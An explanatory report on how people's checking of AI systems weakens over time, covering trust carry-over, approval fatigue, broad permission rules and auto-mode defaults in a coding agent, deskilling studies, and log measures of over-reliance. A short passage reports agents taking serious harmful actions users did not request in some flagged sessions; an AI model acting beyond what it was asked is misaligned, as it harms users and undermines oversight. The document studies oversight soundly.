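Many newer systems change while people are using them. A chatbot that someone first used to correct grammar can now plan a trip, and a coding agent may start to handle email as well as code. These changes can affect how people check a system. People may trust it as much on a new task as on a familiar one, even if it makes more mistakes on the new task. New features may produce more requests for approval, which leaves people less attention for each. The system's developer may also change a default setting, which can lead people to check less without having decided to.

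### Does trust in one function spread to the others?

A system may err more often in some functions than in others, so a careful user would judge the reliability of each function separately. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people do this. Their 36 participants did a tracking task in a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to judge the system as a whole, so a faulty aid lowered their trust in a reliable one.

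Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the sample was small and that the faulty aid made up half of the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one faulty aid, and trust in the reliable aids still fell. Rice and colleagues also asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Those whose imagined flight included oxygen masks dropping by mistake also trusted the plane's other automated devices less. But this may be reasonable, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear.

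Distrust in one part of a system doesn't always spread to the rest. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed, and found that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that most experiments last less than an hour, while Lee and Moray's took place over several days. People may therefore learn to judge a system's parts separately if they use it for longer.

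Lopez and colleagues tested whether a system's design can help. In their experiment, 82 students could adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house by hand or leave it to voice assistants. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked in the living room only 60% of the time. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

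| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

When the rooms shared one voice, the failure in the living room raised trust in the other rooms, the opposite of what happened with the gauges. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judged the rooms together. But the other rooms had worked perfectly throughout, so the higher trust was also more accurate. The number of voices had no reliable effect on how often people used the automation, so separate voices may change people's opinions of a system more than their behaviour.

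### Carrying trust to a harder task

The main danger with a general-purpose assistant is that people see it do one task well and then rely on it for another that it does badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

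People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher an estimate was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 85% would therefore start the next task 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task at 45%.

Part of this link could arise because optimistic people give high estimates for every task. But when Biswas and colleagues left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's next starting estimates. Optimism can't explain that result, because the AI's accuracy on the previous task depended on the random order.

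Participants then changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose someone starts by thinking that the AI is right 75% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. The AI is really right 30% of the time. After they see ten cases with the correct answers, three of which the AI got right, their estimate should fall to (7.5 + 3) / 20, or about 53%. If they move only half as far, their estimate will still be about 64%, more than twice the true rate.

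Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard may be too strict for everyday use, because a model that does well on one task is often good at similar ones. Users go wrong when they give its record on the old task too much weight.

Experience with other people may encourage this mistake. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that many human skills rest on general abilities, and people who see an AI as humanlike may assume that its skills do too. A colleague who explains one tax rule well probably understands others. But according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an AI model may answer one question correctly and then give a plausible, confident and wrong answer to a similar-looking one.

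### The consultant experiment of 2023

In the best-known study of this unevenness, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with 758 management consultants. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results.

On assignments about developing and launching a product, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work about 32% higher. But another case, about brand strategy, required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Of those without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue in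 the interviews, and consultants who used it tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

The experiment shows that professionals can over-rely on AI for a task that looks much like one the AI does well. It did not track how their trust in the AI changed between tasks, so it doesn't show that the AI's success on one task caused the over-reliance on the other.

Current models may also be able to handle the brand case. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that any finding that AI can't do something be retested on each new model. Users' knowledge of a model's limits also goes out of date. Someone who learned in 2023 to redo all of a chatbot's spreadsheet work may now be doing so needlessly. The carry-over Biswas and colleagues found is less likely to become outdated as models improve, because they scripted the AI's answers and measured how people responded.

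### A risk score at sentencing

An institution can also use a tool for a new purpose. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, developed it to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, officials also included it in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Eric Loomis, who received a six-year prison sentence after the judge read such a report, argued that this use of the score violated his right to due process.

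In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider the score, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain the score must also warn judges about its limits, including that its makers did not develop it for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.

Without the validation, the score's error rate in Wisconsin could have differed from its published one. Even an equally accurate score could mislead a judge, because a sentence there, as in Virginia, has to reflect more than the chance of reoffending.

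The case doesn't show how much judges relied on the score. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without it. The ruling also doesn't show that the warning works, and judges who see the same text in every report may stop reading it.

### A heart-sound aid that became unreliable

A system's error rate can also rise while its task appears to stay the same, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

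The advice was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one.

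All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% of cases the physicians got right were also the cases in which they rejected the AI's advice. Yet most of them did not report that the AI had become less reliable. A rising override rate can therefore indicate a fault that users haven't recognised.

A physician who doesn't know the correct answers can notice a decline in the AI's accuracy only through disagreements with it. Suppose the physician, working alone, is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree in an average of 2.6 of ten cases when the AI is right 90% of the time, and in 4.4 when it is right 60% of the time. That difference is easy to miss in ten cases. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in eight, which is much easier to notice, but the physician may still take the disagreements as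 a sign of their own mistakes.

Something like this may have happened in the trial. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common remedy for over-reliance. The accuracy of their first answers did not reliably change over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

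With 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance, although the pattern across the four blocks did differ reliably between the groups. In contrast, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

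The conditions also differed from those in a hospital, because the physicians heard 40 recordings in one session and couldn't examine the patients. In practice, they would have more information, but they might have less time for each case and might have received months of good advice before the fault appeared. The mismatched pictures make it harder to tell how much of the last block's result came from the bad advice.

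### More features, more requests for approval

New features can make people check less carefully even if their trust in the system hasn't increased. In the hospital records, the more reminders clinicians received in one visit, the less likely they were to accept each one. Many harmless requests can also make the important ones seem less worth reading.

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer 20 times a day for permission to change a customer database, and one of these requests is wrong. New features then add 180 requests a day, of which only one in 900 is wrong. The overall share of wrong requests falls from 5% to 0.6%. With the costs in the earlier example of the clerk, checking requests is worthwhile only if more than about 1.7% of them are wrong. The developer should keep reading the 20 database requests and skip the others. But if all 200 look alike and she judges them by the overall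 error rate, she will stop reading the database requests too.

Many users of Claude Code have gone further and created rules that let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) by June 2026. Most of the rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. A user who creates such a broad rule to avoid tiresome requests therefore also stops being asked about the rare dangerous command.

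The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule usually stays in place once someone has created it, so the share can keep rising even if fewer people create rules each week. The growth therefore doesn't show that people were becoming careless at that rate.

People can also become less involved when tasks are harder. Anthropic's February 2026 study also covered agents that other companies build on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

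The two figures compare different tasks, so they don't show that anyone became less careful over time. Both are also upper limits, because Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some supervision may therefore have moved from approving steps to answering the agent's questions, but this helps only if the agent asks about the right things.

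### A new default

A company can change how much people check an AI's actions by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in August 2026. In the new default, called auto mode, software reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several individual and team plans the following week.

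Users who had already set a different default kept it. But a developer who had never opened the settings went from approving actions one by one to approving very few, without forming a new habit. Anthropic made this change deliberately, but to her employer it can look like drift, because nobody at the firm had to decide on it. Auto mode stayed optional for large companies at first so that their administrators could review the change.

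Reducing human review doesn't necessarily reduce safety. In the tester study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It also ignores users' broadest permission rules, so if a developer had let every Python command run without review, software now checks those commands.

Anthropic also analysed sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Most of these users had chosen their own settings, and those who chose auto mode may have used the agent for safer work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and developers on the new default must now remember to do so.

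### Separating changes in people from changes in the product

Records from before and after a change like this are not comparable. If software handles the routine actions and people see mainly the doubtful ones, they will probably reject a larger share of the requests they review. They may look more careful even though they are reviewing far fewer actions with no more attention than before.

A change in the mix of work can have the opposite effect. If people stayed involved in 87% of actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones, their overall involvement would fall from 83% to 71% as complex tasks grew from 20% to 80% of all actions.

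An influx of new users can hide a change in how existing users behave, or be mistaken for one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic says it would expect a stable median in a fast-growing product, because newcomers give the agent less freedom and may offset the behavior of experienced users. After mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Newcomers or a return to smaller work tasks after the holidays may have caused this, though an observer could have mistaken it for growing caution.

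Tracking the same users before and after a product change removes the effect of newcomers. This works best if some of those users don't get the change. For example, a company could introduce a new default on July 1 and record the share of actions that users review in June and in August.

| | June | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users with the new default | 58% | 30% | −28 points |
| People who joined in January and got the new default | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
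| People who joined in January and kept the old default | 62% | 57% | −5 points |

The overall review rate fell by 28 points, but it fell by only 25 among people who had joined in January. Changes in who was using the product therefore explain about three points. Among people who kept the old default, the rate fell by five points from June to August. If the rate for the others would have fallen by the same amount without the new default, the default explains about 20 of their 25 points. Drift or learning explains at most the remaining five.

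This comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike. People who choose to keep manual approval are probably more cautious, and large companies that delay a change may have stricter rules. The company should also count only people who were active in both months. Otherwise, the review rate could rise because the least careful users had left.

The last five points may not come from a change in people either. If an update in July made the agent more reliable for everyone, both groups would have had good reason to check less. It can help to compare people who joined at different times, such as January's newcomers and the previous year's, each after seven months. If these newcomers checked equally often despite using very different versions of the product, experience would be the more likely explanation.

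A person's experience with a system is today's date minus the date they joined. If how much people check the system's output changes steadily, records of these dates can't fully separate the effects of growing experience, gradual improvements to the product, and differences between earlier and later newcomers. A company could isolate the effect of each update by giving it to a random half of its users first. The two halves would have the same experience and the same mix of people on average, so a lasting difference in how much they checked would have to come from the update.

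## Does long use weaken the judgement that checking depends on?

People who have stopped checking a system can start again, but checking helps only if they can still recognise an error. They may lose that ability if the system does the work that used to keep them in practice. So far, the evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that experts lose skills by using it.

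### The argument from 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the classic argument that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who watches the machine and takes over if something goes wrong. Taking over may require more skill than ordinary operation, because the process is probably behaving abnormally. But skills get worse without use, and operators learn how a process works only by controlling it and seeing what happens.

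Bainbridge added that the people supervising automated plants at the time relied on experience from running them by hand, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

Good evidence supports the premise that unused skills decay. Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots in automated cockpits had got worse at skills they rarely practised, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

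Whether the remaining cases need more skill depends on the task. Anyone could have caught the invented court cases in the lawyers' brief by looking them up. There is also little direct evidence that weaker skill makes people worse at catching a system's errors. Most studies measure how well people do the task alone, which is a related but different ability.

Even a skilled person needs to know what has been happening before stepping in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A developer who steps in after a coding agent has worked alone for 45 minutes may have to act without that preparation.

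### Polish doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some dates and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided results from the three months before the clinics introduced the system with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

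| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Dates determined which patients in the later period had an examination with AI, but nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall.

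Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases. Poland also suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways the records didn't show.

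A heavier workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, which doctors had more time for because screening was suspended, so their total workload may have risen much less.

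On days with AI, these doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before its introduction. This is puzzling because AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in a review of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The drop could be due to chance. If it was real, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful even with AI.

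*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the study's other outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because they did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a fall of about 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, but doctors found so few of them that the study could easily have missed a change.

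Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with such long experience could lose skill in three months. They also kept practising, with 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the later period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would be a change in effort rather than skill. The study had no records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether skill or effort had declined.

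### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure differs from the Polish one, so the levels aren't comparable.

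| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's unaided results showed a reliable change between the first and last periods. A small lasting loss is still possible, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors excludes one as large as the Polish estimate.

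Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, since it occurred while the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before their last examinations, and each experienced doctor did about 170 of these on average, so a brief loss could have disappeared during that period. AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

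A closer comparison comes from a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. This counts against even a temporary loss of skill, although three years of ordinary experience could have hidden one. Together, the later studies suggest that a large, general loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely.

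### Programmers learning something new

The evidence from learners is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

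Participants who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a developer most needs to check an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
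|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

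The 12 people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that the lower-scoring group would have learned more by asking for explanations.

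People who write code themselves make more mistakes and have to fix them. Anthropic suggests that this practice helped the group without AI on the quiz. But the quiz came right after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI users would catch up after a few weeks of work with Trio.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The programmers hadn't lost any skill, because they had never used Trio before. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the loss of an existing ability deskilling and the failure to develop one never-skilling. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from a system's bad advice.

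Suppose a trainee finds 40% of the errors in a set of test cases in January. After six months with AI she finds 50%, but she would have found 65% if she had worked without it. She has improved, but by 15 percentage points less than she would have without AI. Comparing her score with her own earlier one wouldn't reveal this shortfall, while comparing it with the scores of trainees who didn't use AI could make it look as if her skill had declined. Trattner makes the same distinction and recommends testing people on new cases after a delay, so that the test doesn't just measure what they remember from practice.

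An organisation can lose skill even if none of its members do. Suppose a team has 20 reviewers who each find 60% of errors. Every year two of them retire, and their replacements, who learned the job with AI, find 40%. After five years the team's average has fallen to 50%. This is Bainbridge's point about later generations. A reviewer who is out of practice may need only a refresher, while one who never learned the work needs training from the beginning.

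### Can AI use improve later unaided work?

Several other studies found that people did worse after using AI. In experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026), some people had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes. After losing it, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. That is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so they were probably less willing to make the effort.

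In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the last phase, though they may already have been struggling. Trattner reports a longer study in which Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. That estimate depends on the assumption that the scores of students who adopted AI at different times would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

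Not every study finds harm. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect afterwards. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a study in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback designed to make them think about their use of AI handed less of the work to it. Their later unaided scores came close to those of people who had practised without AI, but did not exceed them.

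The clearest sign of a benefit comes from competitive programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. In most of the sample, users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work gained skill more slowly. But among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, a contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice shifted more in that direction performed better without AI. This second result probably reflects selection, since people who let AI replace their practice were less likely to qualify. It suggests that AI can help some people learn, but not that it would help a typical user.

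### How weaker skill makes checking less worthwhile

If skill does decline, a check is less likely to find an error, so it saves less money on average. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, each missed error costs $200 and a check costs $2. A clerk who finds 60% of errors saves an average of $2.40 per check, so checking is just worthwhile. If lack of practice lowers the share to 45%, a check saves only $1.80, which is less than it costs, and the clerk has reason to stop. With no practice, the share might fall to 30%, and the system would then have to be wrong in more than 3.3% of cases before checking was worthwhile again.

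Each step is reasonable if the clerk counts only the errors that today's check will prevent. But checking also keeps the clerk in practice for later checks, and a clerk who doesn't count that benefit will stop checking too soon.

Weaker skill can also make the system look more reliable. At first the clerk finds an error in 1.2% of checks. Later, when the clerk notices only 30% of the errors in the cases checked, that figure falls to 0.6%. Counting checks as well as errors prevents people from mistaking less checking for fewer errors, but it doesn't correct for weaker skill. Even a clerk with perfect records would conclude that the system's error rate had halved.

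*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop in a case study of an accounting firm. Growing reliance on automation made both the workers and the organisation complacent. Workers then paid less attention to what they were doing, to maintaining their competence and to assessing the system's output. Their skills eroded as a result, possibly without anyone noticing. A case study can show that such a loop is plausible, but not how common or strong it is.

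How far the loop goes probably depends on how much practice people get without AI. The Japanese and Polish doctors still did many examinations without it, whereas a developer who hands all her coding to an agent may get almost no practice. The loop can also run in reverse if each error people find teaches them what to look for next time.

Preserving people's skill is not enough if they don't use it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with AI. Even with no loss of skill, the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone only after they changed the model to let the person's skill contribute more to the joint result. This outcome follows largely from the model's assumptions, but skill also goes unused in practice when a reviewer who could spot an error approves the case without reading it.

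## What can a system's own records show?

Many decision-support systems log what people do with each recommendation and when, so a reviewer who approves a case without reading it usually leaves a trace. Logs are inexpensive to collect, cover every user and go back months or years, so they can reveal slow changes that a one-hour experiment would miss. But they don't record what people were thinking. An approval after four seconds could come from an expert who saw at once that the advice was right, or from someone who never looked at it.

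### What each signal can mean

The table shows how six common signals tend to look under four harmful patterns, and which harmless changes can look the same.

| Signal | Rote acceptance | Routine dismissal | Abandonment | Micromanagement | Harmless change that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Near zero | Near 100% | Steady, at the rate of chance disagreement | High | The system got better or worse |
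| Time per decision | Short, even for hard cases | Short, even for serious warnings | Back to what it was before the system | Long, even for trivial cases | People got faster with practice, or the cases changed |
| Supporting evidence opened | Rarely | Rarely | Case file often, system's advice rarely | Almost always | The main screen now shows the evidence |
| Size of edits | Few or none | Whole recommendation discarded | Person writes their own version | Many small edits | Drafts improved, or the house style changed |
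| Interruptions | Few | Person stops the system early | Person stops starting it | Frequent | Tasks got harder, or the system got slower |
| Stated reasons | None | Same stock reason each time | None, or "own judgement" | Mostly about details | The menu of reasons changed |

Override rates are especially easy to misread, because someone who ignores a system will still agree with it much of the time. If the person and the system are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A person who ignores the system would therefore have a steady override rate of 32%, which could be mistaken for selective use.

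A high override rate doesn't prove that users are dismissing alerts out of habit. Doctors override 49% to 96% of alerts, often with good reason, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The review article *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* gives reasons such as duplicate alerts, bad timing and exceptions that the doctor already knows about.

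Stated reasons would help tell these cases apart, but some logs don't include them. The database used in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, didn't include the reasons for overrides or their outcomes, so the researchers could not judge whether the overrides were appropriate. When a system asks for a reason, people may pick the first one on the menu every time.

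The way a log counts events can also mislead. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* studied alerts that prompt clinicians to help patients stop smoking. Postponed alerts came back later. If a log counts each postponement as a dismissal, a clinician who postpones an alert three times and then acts on it would have a dismissal rate of 75%, even though the alert worked.

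Time per decision is most useful for detecting reviews that were too short. If a contract takes at least a minute to read, someone who approves it in five seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) linked patterns in users' mouse movements and clicks to over-reliance on a language model. Highly over-reliant users switched repeatedly between the model's page and the task page, scrolling briefly through the model's output before each click on the task. Pausing before writing a prompt was also associated with high over-reliance. These patterns may depend on the task and the layout of the screen.

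Logs should also record people's use of the evidence separately from their use of the system's explanations of its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more but the underlying evidence less, a difference that a combined log could hide. However, stated reliance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in evidence use, so someone who seldom opens the evidence isn't necessarily over-relying on the AI.

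The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since adding the word "not" can reverse a decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, would record the agent's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change. Reviewers would also mark whether they had preserved the draft's intent. For example, an insurance reviewer might keep a decision about coverage but explain it better. Many such edits could point to a poor template or micromanagement. If reviewers often change the decision itself, the system may be getting those cases wrong, or the reviewers may be overriding good advice.

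Interruptions are similarly ambiguous, as the Claude Code figures showed. It would help to record what users did next, such as correcting the agent, repeating the same request or finishing the work themselves.

### Measures that use the correct answer

If the correct answers become known, an organisation can measure whether people follow the right advice. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for systems that record a person's decision both before and after the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define them as follows:

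Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the system's would score 1 on both. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 yes-or-no cases in January and another 200 in July, and initially disagrees with the system in 60 cases each month.

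| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrong at first, advice right | 40 | 40 |
| Switched to the right answer | 28 | 36 |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 90% |
| Reviewer right at first, advice wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Kept the right answer | 8 | 3 |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 15% |
| Right decisions gained minus right decisions lost | 16 | 19 |

By July the reviewer gives up a right answer much more often when the advice is wrong, but the net number of decisions improved by the advice also rises by three. This is a change for the better if all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes caused by wrong advice are twice as serious as the others, however, the net benefit falls from 4 (28 − 24) to 2 (36 − 34). With only 20 relevant cases in each month, the fall in self-reliance could be due to chance.

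These measures are often impractical because many systems show their advice before the person has decided anything. An organisation could ask people to decide before seeing the advice, but that takes time and may change how they respond to it.

For numerical decisions, such as sales forecasts, researchers often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final decision − first decision| ÷ |advice − first decision|

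If a planner first forecasts 100 sales, sees a system's forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight given to the advice is 30/40 = 0.75. The weight would be close to 1 if the planner accepted the system's forecasts by rote, and close to 0 if the planner had stopped using them. It measures how far the advice moved the planner but doesn't show whether the change was right. If actual sales were 110, a weight of 0.25 would have been best.

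Signal detection theory doesn't require a first decision. It separates how well people tell wrong recommendations from right ones (sensitivity) from how ready they are to reject a recommendation. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects, which is the catch rate, and F the share of right recommendations that they reject. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

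The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before rejecting a recommendation.

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong. The table shows two ways in which a reviewer's override rate could fall from 16% to 8%.

| | Before | After: less ready to reject | After: worse at spotting errors |
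|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (H) | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Right recommendations rejected (F) | 10% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Override rate | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1.17 |

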